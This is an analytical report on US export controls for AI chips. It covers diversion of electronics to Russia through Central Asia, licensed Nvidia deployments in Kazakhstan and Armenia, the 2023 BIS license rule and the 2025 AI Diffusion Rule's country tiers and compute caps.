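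Armenia and Kyrgyzstan do not border Russia, so goods sent from either to Russia must cross another country or go by air. Armenia's only land route to Russia runs through Georgia. Georgia, Azerbaijan, Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan are outside the Eurasian Economic Union, and these five can still inspect goods leaving for Russia. Russian customs also inspects goods arriving from them, but has no reason to enforce American rules.

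Some goods never reach the destination declared on their paperwork. Trucks from Europe to Kazakhstan often cross Russia, and the cargo can stay there. Re: Russia (2023) describes a Latvian freight company, connected to a Kazakh shell firm, that sent more than 250 shipments of electronics and other products in one month of 2022. Seventy-one contained goods already banned for import into Russia, and the customs papers had no record of the electronics entering Kazakhstan.

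### Kazakhstan's trade before and after

Kazakhstan has the most detailed public figures. The table shows its recorded exports to Russia.

| Category | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Microchips | $245,000 | $18 million |
| Advanced semiconductors | $12,000 | $3.7 million |
| Electronics and mobile phones, January to October | about $32 million | over $575 million |

The microchip figures come from OCCRP, and those for advanced semiconductors come from The Moscow Times (2023). The last row comes from *Re-export Hub*, an article by the Central Asian analysis group CABAR, which reports that the 2022 figure was 18 times the previous year's. All the figures started low, so the growth rates look more dramatic than the amounts.

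Kazakhstan's microchip imports also rose, from $35 million to over $75 million. The increase was more than twice the value of the microchips Kazakhstan recorded sending to Russia. Some of the additional chips may have stayed in the country, and others may have gone to Russia unrecorded. In 2023, Kazakhstan sold Russia $19.9 million worth of semiconductor devices, a separate category that includes diodes and transistors. That was about 53 percent more than in 2022, according to OEC, a trade-data site.

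*The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) tested whether sanctions explain this kind of growth. It compared EU and UK exports of sanctioned and other goods to Russia's neighbours and to the rest of the world, before and after March 2022. Exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by 50 to 252 percent. Exports of sanctioned goods rose about 30 percent more than exports of other goods, although the two had followed similar trends before the war. General growth in the three economies should have raised both by similar amounts.

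But the increase in sanctioned goods going to the three countries was only about a tenth of the fall in direct exports to Russia. The share was much higher for some products. Chupilkin and colleagues warn that records of trade inside the union are probably incomplete, and they found signs that goods were disappearing in transit.

The region was also a secondary route for the chips that Western governments most want to keep from Russia's weapons makers. According to *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, Russia usually imported $80 million to $100 million worth of these chips a month before 2022. Exports from all the transshipment countries in that analysis peaked at almost $10 million a month, while China and Hong Kong became major suppliers.

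### What Russia was buying

In January 2023, a company in Stuttgart called Elix-St sent 2,598 microchips to Da Group 22, a Kazakh company registered in March 2022. The same month, Da Group 22 sent the same number to Stek, a Moscow trader. OCCRP found that a couple with a Russian defense-related business co-owned Elix-St and that their son appeared to own Da Group 22. Stek's main customer made robots that the Russian military uses to clear mines.

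Elix-St's lawyers said the company had been told that the chips were "for dashcams" and had end-user certificates for some sales. They denied that the son owned Da Group 22, but the corporate record they produced as proof was out of date. Elix-St had supplied Da Group 22 with parts used in many kinds of equipment, from makers such as Texas Instruments and Infineon. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, found both Kazakh and Kyrgyz companies selling dual-use electronics to Russian firms that had supplied the defense industry.

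The evidence on Uzbekistan is thinner. The Diplomat's *Following China's Export of Sanctioned Goods Through Central Asia to Russia* (2024) reports that Uzbek exports of machinery and of electrical equipment to Russia rose sharply in 2022. The machinery category covers computers, including AI servers, but also unrelated goods such as boilers, so the increase does not show whether AI servers were among the exports.

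Kazakhstan's total recorded microchip trade with Russia in 2022 was worth about as much as 70 AI servers, at the price per server that Shreya declared for its 1,111 servers. Customs officers would class a complete server as a computer rather than a microchip, so the growth in microchip exports is not evidence of server shipments.

Kazakhstan requires exporters to have a license for dual-use goods on a control list approved in June 2023, according to its State Revenue Committee. The government has been less clear about exports to Russia. In October 2023, a deputy trade minister reportedly said the country had banned exports of 106 goods to Russia, including chips, but the ministry then denied it (The Moscow Times, *Kazakhstan Denies Ban on Exports to Russia*, 2023). Even a firm ban would be hard to enforce without customs checks at the border.

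### Why AI chips seem to have gone elsewhere

Yle's data on Russian imports of Nvidia products is a good place to look for a Central Asian route, but LB.ua's account of the data names no country in Central Asia or the Caucasus. It lists China, the UAE, Thailand and Serbia among the sources, with a few consignments passing through Finland. Most suppliers made a single delivery. The Chinese reseller that advertised B300 servers to Russian buyers in 2026 offered to ship them through Hong Kong.

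The customs union makes it easier to get goods into Russia, but it doesn't help traders buy AI servers, which have needed a US license in these countries since October 2023, as they have in Dubai. Legal supplies were also tiny. An Armenian order for 64 H100s took more than a year to arrive, according to ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. Traders therefore had few AI chips to divert, but the US has since approved tens of thousands.

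### Kazakhstan's purchases

In April 2025, a Kazakh vice-minister said the country had started with cheap, fairly weak Nvidia chips because those were what it was first allowed to buy. Kazakhstan expected to receive H200s worth $40 million to $50 million within three or four months. According to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан закупил чипы почти на 50 млн долларов для суперкомпьютера*, he said permission to import the chips mattered more than good payment terms. The H200 supercomputer opened later that year at the national center Alem.cloud, and BIN.ua's *Казахстан підписав із Nvidia меморандум про намір придбати ШІ-чіпи на $2 млрд* calls it the largest in Central Asia.

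In November 2025, Nvidia signed a $2 billion memorandum covering chips for Kazakhstan's digital ministry and Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia to Supply AI Chips Worth $2 Billion to Kazakhstan*. The memorandum is neither an order nor a license. In October 2026, Freedom's chief executive, Timur Turlov, said the company was ordering up to 300 B300 servers, or 2,400 chips, for a planned $2 billion AI hub. Turlov was born in Russia but gave up his citizenship and cut his business ties there, according to Bryanski's Reuters report, *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*. His order, like any other, would need US approval.

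The largest project is at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining town in northern Kazakhstan, where the government is developing a site called Data Center Valley. The government describes a $10 billion investment in 100,000 chips. When Firebird, an American cloud startup, signed the agreement in June 2026, the parties were still discussing how to spend $5 billion of that, according to The Times of Central Asia.

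The licensed part is smaller. In October 2026, UA.News' *Firebird.ai receives license for 45,000 Nvidia GPUs for Kazakhstan* reported a US license for 45,000 chips for a data center that Firebird is building with the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom, due to open in the third quarter of 2027. Firebird had already said in August that it had 125 megawatts at the site and export authorization from BIS, according to BIC Magazine's *Firebird opens the region's largest AI factory and announces global expansion*. The two announcements may well concern the same approval. Nvidia's current racks of 72 chips draw about 140 kilowatts each, so 45,000 chips would need about 114 megawatts after adding 30 percent for cooling and other equipment, which is within the site's 125 megawatts.

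### Firebird in Armenia

Armenia received its chips first. Firebird applied in early 2025 and received the first batch in August, according to ServerNews. On 8 August, Armenia and the United States signed a memorandum on semiconductors and AI. Firebird (2026) announced a US license for another 41,000 GB300 chips during Vice President JD Vance's visit to Yerevan in February 2026. The license would bring the project to about 50,000 chips and $4 billion. It covered more chips than the approvals that the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain had received three months earlier, which were for up to 35,000 chips each.

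The data center opened in August 2026 in Hrazdan, 45 kilometers from Yerevan. Local users get 20 percent of its capacity, and the rest goes to foreign customers, including the American company Perplexity. Firebird plans to have more than 70,000 chips and 300 megawatts there by the end of 2027. *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* (Constantin, 2026) treats the license as more important than the number of chips.

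At opening, the site had 15 megawatts, enough for about 6,000 chips in racks of the same kind. The other 44,000 or so can't run in Hrazdan until the site has much more power. There is no sign that they arrived early, but any that did would have to be in storage, where inspectors should count them.

Uzbekistan does not seem to have announced a US license on this scale.

### What Washington was promised

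Neither Firebird nor the US government has published the conditions of these licenses. In its February announcement, Firebird mentioned "full compliance with U.S. regulatory frameworks" but said nothing specific about re-export, Russia or China. The conditions may still be strict, since BIS doesn't normally publish license terms. But when the Commerce Department approved the sales to G42 and Humain, it publicly said that both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The Gulf buyers had also accepted explicit limits on Chinese access.

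A promise not to re-export the chips would add little to existing law, because sending them to Russia or China already requires another US license. Inspections, regular reports and limits on who may use the computers would add more, but it isn't known whether these licenses include them.

In November 2026, a Kazakhtelecom executive said that neither Kazakh companies nor the country's security services would have access to data held by tenants of Data Center Valley, according to Interfax's *Казахстан пока не видит рисков для реализации проекта "Долина ЦОДов"* (2026). This assurance protects the tenants but gives Washington no information about who they will be.

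Kazakhstan has also avoided choosing between the United States and China. In 2026, it joined both Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, and WAICO, China's international AI cooperation body. A draft State Department note reportedly said that WAICO members could not take part in Pax Silica, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio later said that Central Asian countries could work with anyone on AI infrastructure, according to UA.News.

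Smuggling chips out of Firebird's data centers would be difficult. An American company runs them, foreign customers pay for most of the computing in Armenia, and missing racks would soon be noticed because capacity would fall. Russian companies can more easily rent computing power in the region. A decree that Vladimir Putin signed in November 2026, after attacks on Russian data centers, lets them use foreign data centers with the approval of the security services. At least three of Russia's ten largest data center operators were already talking to Central Asian providers, partly about renting AI chips, according to an anonymous source in iXBT's *Российские компании попросили разрешить им использовать зарубежные дата-центры* (2026).

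So far, the demand seems to be mostly for backup sites, and Kazakhstan has little capacity for more. Kommersant's *Облака на прокат* (2026) reports that the country's whole commercial data center market is about the size of one large Russian facility. Kazakhtelecom's data centers, which make up nearly half of that market, are 95 percent full. Experts told the newspaper that the new cluster at Ekibastuz was unlikely to accept Russian clients because it is being built for American chips and an American tenant.

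Locally owned clusters such as Alem.cloud and Freedom's planned hub have no American operator to turn a Russian customer away. There is no evidence that either has rented AI chips to a Russian customer. But President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Putin in Moscow that month that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and the technology company Yandex were welcome in Kazakhstan. A Kazakh subsidiary of either company would need a US license to buy Nvidia servers, which makes renting more attractive.

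## The 2023 license requirement for the Middle East and Central Asia

Buyers in the Gulf, Central Asia and the Caucasus have needed a US license for data center AI chips since November 2023. BIS based the requirement on its existing country lists for missile technology and national security, so it covered Saudi Arabia and Turkmenistan but not Malaysia or India.

### The letters of summer 2023

Nvidia gave the first public sign of the requirement in a filing dated 28 August 2023. The US government had told the company of a license requirement for some A100 and H100 products going to "certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East", according to the passage quoted in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries*. Nvidia had received the notice in the quarter that ended on 30 July. The company did not name the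 countries or give a reason. AMD received a similar notice, according to Reuters' *U.S. says it has not blocked chip sales to Middle East* (2023).

On 31 August, a Commerce Department spokesperson replied that the administration "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East". This didn't contradict Nvidia, which had reported a license requirement rather than a ban. Al-Monitor's *US denies it had 'blocked' AI chip sales* (2023) noted that the department had not directly addressed the license restrictions. The department also declined to discuss letters to particular companies, and neither Nvidia nor AMD said whether BIS had refused it a license.

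Nvidia told the press that the requirement "doesn't affect a meaningful portion of our revenue", according to the South China Morning Post. Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries* reported that about 13.9 percent of the company's $13.5 billion in sales that quarter, or roughly $1.9 billion, came from outside the United States, China and Taiwan. The Gulf's share of that was probably small, although Nvidia's figures are based on billing location and may count some chips bound for the Gulf under other countries.

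The best clue to the motive is from 2022, when Washington first restricted sales of the two chips to China. Officials told Nvidia that they wanted to prevent military users in China from getting the chips, including by diversion. In *Nvidia filing shows US extends AI chip ban beyond China and Russia*, Lin reported that the Guardian similarly interpreted the new requirement as a measure against resale to China. Lin added that both chips were still appearing on Chinese black markets.

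BIS can act quickly by letter, but a letter binds only the company that receives it. A reseller in Singapore that already owned H100s could still have sent them to Riyadh without a license. In 2022, BIS sent Nvidia a letter and soon afterward published a rule that applied to everyone. It followed the same sequence in 2023.

### Which chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) published the general rule in October, and it took effect on 17 November. Companies had asked for longer notice of such rules. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given buyers in China time to stockpile.

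The rule sorts AI chips into two classes by TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. BIS added density because a buyer could otherwise match a restricted chip by combining several smaller ones. The upper class, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for a chip with a density of 5.92 or more. Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, just above the 4,800 threshold, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The lower class, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a moderate density.

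Sellers to the Gulf and Central Asia needed an individual license only for chips in the upper class that were designed or marketed for data centers. For the rest, including powerful gaming cards, BIS created a license exception, a standing permission that replaces individual licenses. Anyone shipping such a chip to China had to notify BIS 25 days in advance, but a seller to Kazakhstan needed only a written purchase order and a customer that wasn't a military user. Shops there could therefore keep importing gaming cards.

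BIS also had to extend its foreign direct product rule, the basis for its authority over most Taiwan-made chips. Until then, the version of the rule for AI chips had covered only shipments to China and Macau. Without the change, a factory in Taiwan might have been able to ship H100s directly to Riyadh outside US jurisdiction.

### Which countries

The rule's formula (D:1, D:4 and D:5, less A:5 and A:6) and the groups in the Code of Federal Regulations give this list for the region:

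| Area | Countries covered | Main reason for listing |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf | Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, UAE | Missile technology (D:4) |
| Rest of the Middle East and North Africa | Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Syria, Yemen | Missile technology, arms embargoes or both |
| Central Asia | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan | National security (D:1) |
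| South Caucasus | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia | National security (D:1) |

Other US sanctions already barred most sales to Iran and Syria. The list also included Vietnam, which is outside the region. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East* mentions Vietnam along with Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

For the rest of the world, BIS added the headquarters rule, which applied only when the seller knew the order was for a covered company. BIS had in mind Chinese cloud companies that might build data centers abroad. It seems to have expected trouble with the knowledge requirement, because it asked the public whether sellers could get the information needed to determine where a foreign company was headquartered.

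Until the end of 2025, BIS let companies in covered countries receive AI chips without a license in order to assemble, test or distribute them. Neither the company nor the final users could have a parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and the final use had to be outside the covered countries. BIS wanted to avoid disrupting supply chains, but the exemption could have let a Dubai distributor receive H100s without a license for a customer in India, or for a shell company posing as one. No public case appears to involve this exemption.

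### One order from three buyers

For most countries covered by the license requirement, BIS adopted a "presumption of approval", meaning that it would grant a license unless it found a reason not to. It kept a presumption of denial for deliveries to Macau or any D:5 country, and for buyers located anywhere that were headquartered in one of those places.

Suppose three companies each ordered 100 eight-chip H100 servers, worth about $25 million, in January 2024:

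| Buyer | License needed? | How BIS would review it |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi firm, for a data center in Riyadh | Yes, because Saudi Arabia is in D:4 | Presumption of approval |
| Indian firm, for a data center in Mumbai | No, because India is in A:5 | No application to review |
| Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese firm | Yes, because the UAE is in D:4 and because of the Chinese parent | Presumption of denial |

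The company selling to the Saudi firm would have to tell BIS who was buying the servers and how they would be used. BIS could then consult other agencies about the buyer, attach conditions or refuse the license. No US agency would see the Indian firm's order, so only the seller would check it.

The Chinese firm could also hide its ownership by registering the Dubai company in a private individual's name. BIS might be fooled and start from a presumption of approval, but the company would still have to submit an application that officials could investigate. If the same individual registered the company in Mumbai, no application would be required. Even a lenient license requirement can therefore help officials catch some front companies that the headquarters rule misses.

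BIS did little to help sellers catch the others. The rule added five "red flags", warning signs that should make a seller ask more questions, but they concern chip factories, supercomputers and chip designs. None covers a newly registered company that orders more servers than it has the electricity to run.

### The reasons BIS gave

BIS said it widened the scope mainly to obstruct diversion through third countries, particularly those with "AI commercial and research ties to the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). It also cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025) likewise attributes the UAE's inclusion to concern that China could get chips through intermediaries.

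BIS said its information came from public reporting, comments on the 2022 rule and the intelligence community, but it did not name an intermediary country, company or shipment when it explained the wider scope. Its statement is good evidence of officials' concerns in 2023 but weak evidence that chips were going through any particular Gulf state.

The concerns also needed different remedies. A license requirement for Saudi Arabia makes it harder to buy chips there and resell them to China, while the headquarters rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to equip its own data center in Malaysia. Neither clearly stops a Chinese company from renting computing power from a Saudi or Malaysian firm that bought its chips lawfully. BIS recognized this and asked cloud providers how they could identify customers training large AI models, but it did not restrict such rentals in the 2023 rule.

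### Missile lists as a guide to chip smuggling

BIS acknowledged that the added countries were in their country groups because of national security, missile proliferation or US arms embargoes. It did not explain why those groups should match the countries with AI ties to China, and they matched poorly.

The license requirement did not cover most of the places that later appeared in the big cases. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were in none of the three country groups, and India and Taiwan were exempt as partners. Company-1 (in Bangkok, according to Bloomberg's sources) and Megaspeed in Singapore dominate Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. Shreya's servers left India for Russia months after the rule took effect, and most of the Keelung servers that reached China allegedly went through Indonesia.

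The lists also covered Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, which have hardly any market for AI servers, and Oman and Bahrain, which do not feature in any well-known smuggling case. Because Iraq and Lebanon are under US arms embargoes, an Iraqi university's application faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese university's. Including Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia made more sense, but not for the reason BIS emphasized. BIS said it was worried about diversion to China and Macau, while the evidence of diversion through those three countries concerns ordinary chips going to Russia.

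Vietnam was the clearest case of the lists correctly predicting a diversion route. C4ADS and AEOW/INPACT both found in trade records that restricted Nvidia chips had gone through the country to China. But a license requirement does not stop people who never apply for a license, and some of those shipments took place, or may have taken place, after the rule.

The comparison is a little unfair to BIS, because the rule itself probably steered smugglers toward countries it didn't cover, as any partial list would have. Exporters also already knew the existing country groups, and using them let BIS cover the UAE without publicly accusing a friendly government of tolerating smuggling. BIS did not give these as its reasons, but they may well have influenced its choice.

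Requiring licenses for too many countries does little harm if BIS approves honest buyers quickly, whereas leaving out a risky country can lead to the diversion of thousands of chips. On that reasoning, BIS's worse mistake was leaving out Southeast Asia. The harm to honest buyers in the Gulf depended on how BIS handled their applications, and in 2024 it became slow to process some of them.

### Slow licenses in 2024

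At the end of May 2024, Bloomberg reported that US officials had slowed the licensing of large AI chip shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the national security implications of AI development there. According to AJOT's *US is slowing AI chip exports to Middle East by Nvidia, AMD*, a reprint of that report, officials had delayed or not answered license applications over the previous several weeks. One source said these included applications for sales to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Officials were focusing on high-volume sales but had not firmly defined a large shipment, and it was unclear how long the review would take.

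The report relied on unnamed people, and the Commerce Department did not confirm a slowdown. A delay of several weeks is not unusual in itself, since BIS took 38 days on average to process an application in fiscal 2023, when it handled nearly 38,000 and approved 85 percent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. But it was unusual that officials were reportedly holding applications back on purpose under a policy that presumed approval.

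Workload is unlikely to explain the delay. BIS had predicted the rule would add about 200 license applications a year, roughly half a percent of the number it already processed. Even if the true number was several times higher, the Gulf applications would have been a small part of BIS's caseload. The sources said Washington wanted time to work out a strategy for advanced chips overseas and was negotiating over who would manage and secure the data centers.

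In its defense, the Commerce Department said that protecting national security was its highest priority and that it carried out "extensive due diligence through an interagency process" for the most advanced technologies. Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, had visited the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait that month, and a person familiar with the trip said she had indicated progress with the UAE on chip controls.

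Officials had some reason to be cautious, because the Saudi and Emirati governments wanted very large numbers of chips while also doing business with Chinese technology companies. Saudi Arabia had just agreed with Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, on a research center in Riyadh. Al-Monitor (2024) reported that a fund linked to the Saudi state had announced an investment in a Chinese rival of OpenAI. Both deals are examples of the AI ties to China that BIS had mentioned in the rule, though neither is evidence of chip diversion.

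Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras, a smaller American maker of AI chips, all declined to comment on the delays. Nvidia's shares closed 3.8 percent lower on the day of the report. In November 2023, Nvidia told investors that China and the other affected destinations had brought in about a quarter of its data center revenue. It expected sales there to fall significantly, but growth elsewhere to more than make up for the fall (Fortune, 2023). The delays may not have hurt Nvidia much, because buyers were competing for every H100 and it could sell a server held up on its way to Riyadh to someone else.

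In comments on the 2022 controls, some companies had already complained that the rules were too complex for smaller firms, which might break them by accident or turn away lawful business to be safe. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS rejected the complaint about complexity but said it shared the concern about controls that put US companies at a disadvantage. The warning about Chinese products was premature for the Gulf in 2024, because Chinese chipmakers were struggling to supply even their own market.

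Gulf governments had more to lose from the delays, but they wanted American chips, which gave them a reason to bargain rather than protest. Senior officials and companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia said they would meet US requests to keep Chinese supply chains separate or to give up Chinese technology altogether. Export licenses were a major part of the negotiations over Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

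Little is public about smaller buyers in other countries on the list. Licensing probably contributed to Armenia's long wait for 64 H100s, but supply was tight everywhere, and Nvidia may have filled larger orders first.

Bloomberg's sources said part of the concern was that Chinese companies would use the chips through data centers in the Middle East. Tom's Hardware also listed resale to China and military use as worries. The 2023 rule did not generally restrict remote use, but BIS could set conditions in a Gulf data center's license on who could use the facility. Officials therefore had a reason to delay the largest orders until they decided what conditions to require.

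## Country tiers and compute caps in the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

The 2023 license requirement did not cover most of the countries where the big diversion cases later emerged. In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to fix this by requiring a license for every country and capping how many chips most of them could buy. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration dropped it two days before that deadline, so BIS never enforced the caps. But to write them, BIS had to name the governments it trusted with AI chips and decide how many chips it would risk sending to the others, both of which it had previously avoided.

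### Why BIS wanted a worldwide rule

Earlier controls kept even small numbers of chips away from China and other countries of concern. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), addressed large exports of chips to all other countries. BIS argued that any export of advanced AI models, or of the means to produce them, adds to the risk of theft or diversion, even if BIS has vetted the buyer and the country is an ally with strong export controls. As in 2023, it cited public reports of Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries.

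BIS also wanted the largest AI training clusters to be in low-risk countries. Companies elsewhere could develop any model "short of the frontier", meaning any but the most advanced. This second aim has little to do with smuggling. A country could account for every chip it imported and still hit its cap, because BIS did not want anyone to train a frontier model there. For similar reasons, BIS required a license to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

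BIS expected the rule to add only about 800 submissions to its workload. It presumably assumed that exceptions would cover most of the trade.

### Who was in each tier

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers. The first was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose partners whose governments had measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and which had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States.

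Companies from these countries could generally keep buying chips without a license. They had to certify that they would get BIS's permission before passing the chips to a company from outside the group or renting such a company enough computing power to train a frontier model. Exporters had to send BIS the certificate only for buyers receiving 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

The third tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, including China and Russia, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* places every country outside the first and third tiers in the second. The second tier therefore included India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Kazakhstan, along with Switzerland and Yemen.

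| Country | License needed before the rule? | Tier | What would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | No | First | Buyers had to sign a certificate |
| India, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia | No | Second | License for all but small orders, and a cap |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Armenia | Yes, with a presumption of approval | Second | A cap, but perhaps no license for small orders |
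| China, Russia | Yes, with a presumption of denial | Third | Nothing |

A company's tier depended on its ultimate parent as well as its location. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that would count as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it. The 2023 headquarters rule already had this effect. Likewise, an Indian company could not avoid second-tier status by putting its servers in Frankfurt, because the first-tier exception covered only companies with a first-tier parent.

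### Disputes over placement

Ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first tier and 17 were in the second. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the absence of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania from the first tier especially striking, given their support for American security policy since Russia invaded Ukraine. It inferred that Washington was applying an unofficial filter, favouring governments whose re-export controls and enforcement matched its own. This filter closely resembles the first criterion BIS published. But BIS did not explain any individual placement, so Poland could not tell which criterion it had failed.

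Splitting the EU also put a tier boundary where there are no customs checks. A German company that sent a server to a buyer in Warsaw without a license would have broken US rules, but no customs officer would have inspected the truck. Enforcement would have relied on the German company's certificate. Kazakhstan's border with Russia also lacks customs checks.

India could complain that BIS had treated it as a trusted partner in group A:5 and was now placing it in the second tier with Kazakhstan. CSIS suggests that India's legacy of nonalignment counted against it. A more specific possible reason is that the Shreya sanctions were less than three months old and the Indian government maintained that exports like Shreya's were legal. On the first criterion, the second tier seems right for India.

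The same criterion makes Taiwan's place in the first tier hard to defend. Taiwan did not control AI chip sales to China, and the alleged Super Micro scheme was already running through the island. There is no comparable public case against Poland. BIS may have thought Taiwan's other controls were enough, but it also had a practical reason to include Taiwan, since TSMC makes the chips there. CSIS lists Taiwan among the first tier's "semiconductor heavyweights", with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The tiers seem to have reflected alliances and industrial importance at least as much as the risk of diversion.

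The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) objected to ranking countries at all. It argued that the rule was very unlikely to work and implied a world order in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest.

### The caps in H100s

BIS set the caps in TPP, so a more powerful chip uses up more of the allowance. Dividing by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives these figures:

| Limit for second-tier countries | TPP | H100-equivalents |
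|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, per country for 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave assurances | up to 1.58 billion | up to 100,000 |
| One vetted company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One vetted company in one country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| One vetted company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

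The 790 million cap covered three years in total and excluded chips that arrived before 2025. BIS would presume approval up to the cap and then refuse further applications. Every second-tier country got the same cap, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", according to *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a critique by the American research firm Rhodium Group. BIS did not adjust the cap for India's population or Singapore's history as a billing center for Nvidia sales.

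Chips for data center operators that BIS had approved in advance as validated end users did not count toward the country's cap. BIS set these operators' limits at roughly a cluster size 12 months, or one generation, behind what it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models.

A government could get its cap raised by up to 100 percent by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. The list of such governments was empty when BIS published it. An exporter could start the process by applying for a license above the cap and naming the foreign officials to contact. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance controlling technology, promoting US products and gaining leverage for deals with other countries. The larger cap was one source of that leverage.

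### India's allowance

India's 50,000 H100s would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers. At $200,000 to $250,000 each, the servers would cost between $1.25 billion and $1.6 billion. At 13 kilowatts each, they would need about 81 megawatts. That is a large data center, but little computing capacity for a country of 1.4 billion people over three years.

Shreya's 1,111 servers, with about 8,900 chips, would have used 18 percent of the allowance. The order was also more than five times the small-order limit for one company, so Shreya would have needed a license or at least five other companies with different parents to split the order with. It could not have bought from an Indian distributor under the small-order exception, which covered only direct exports and re-exports to the final owner. An exporter had to notify BIS before any shipment of more than 3.2 million TPP, or about 25 servers. Shreya could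 still have lied, but BIS would have had a chance to ask questions before the servers shipped.

India's total supply could have been much larger than 50,000 chips, because Indian companies could apply for the separate allowance for vetted firms and American cloud companies could also build data centers there.

### Limits on American cloud companies

A company from the first tier could apply for a single approval to build data centers in most of the world. In return, it could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power in countries outside the first tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

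An American cloud company with 1 million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in second-tier countries, with at most 70,000 in India, which is more than India's ordinary cap. Three such companies could have put 210,000 there. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* page confirms that these companies' chips would not have counted against India's allocation.

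The percentage limits would not have forced most of the industry to move. CSIS cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States and more than three-quarters in the first tier. Oracle was an exception. CSIS thought its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably take it over the 7 percent limit, and an Oracle executive published several posts attacking the rule.

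### How a cap limits diversion

The number of chips smuggled out of a country equals the number it imports multiplied by the share diverted. License reviews and inspections are meant to reduce that share, while a cap limits imports, so the cap prevents the most smuggling when those checks fail. If BIS would otherwise license 200,000 chips for Thailand and 10 percent were diverted, a cap of 50,000 would cut the loss from 20,000 chips to 5,000. If the checks failed badly and 60 percent were diverted, the same cap would cut the loss from 120,000 to 30,000.

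CSIS, though critical of the rule, describes the caps as "an admission of the practical limits of enforcement", meant to reduce the surplus computing power that might reach China. The biggest alleged cases support this argument. Epoch AI attributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents to Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro indictment. That is nearly three times what Thailand could have imported under ordinary licenses in three years, so the cap would have limited a false end user even if it had passed every review.

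BIS weakened the cap in one respect by defining it as an installed base, so chips would stop counting toward it after damage, resale, relocation or "loss". A smuggler could have reported diverted servers as broken or lost and asked to replace them, though unreported servers would still count toward the cap. It isn't clear how BIS would have handled such a request, because under the rule it would also add up the chips it had licensed since 2025, and that total would not fall when servers disappeared.

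The rule also set no overall cap. With roughly 150 countries in the second tier, the allowances added up to about 7.5 million H100s, far more than anyone thinks smugglers have moved. A smuggler who had used up Thailand's allowance could start again in the Philippines. Each country would have required a new front company, a new license and a believable reason for a big data center, which would have been inconvenient but not impossible.

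### The small-order gap

The most serious weakness was the exemption for small orders, which let each buyer get up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license, worth roughly $42 million to $53 million in complete servers. These chips did not count toward the country's cap, and the rule did not limit the number of buyers or their combined orders. Thirty shell companies could have bought as many chips in one year as the country could buy under license in three.

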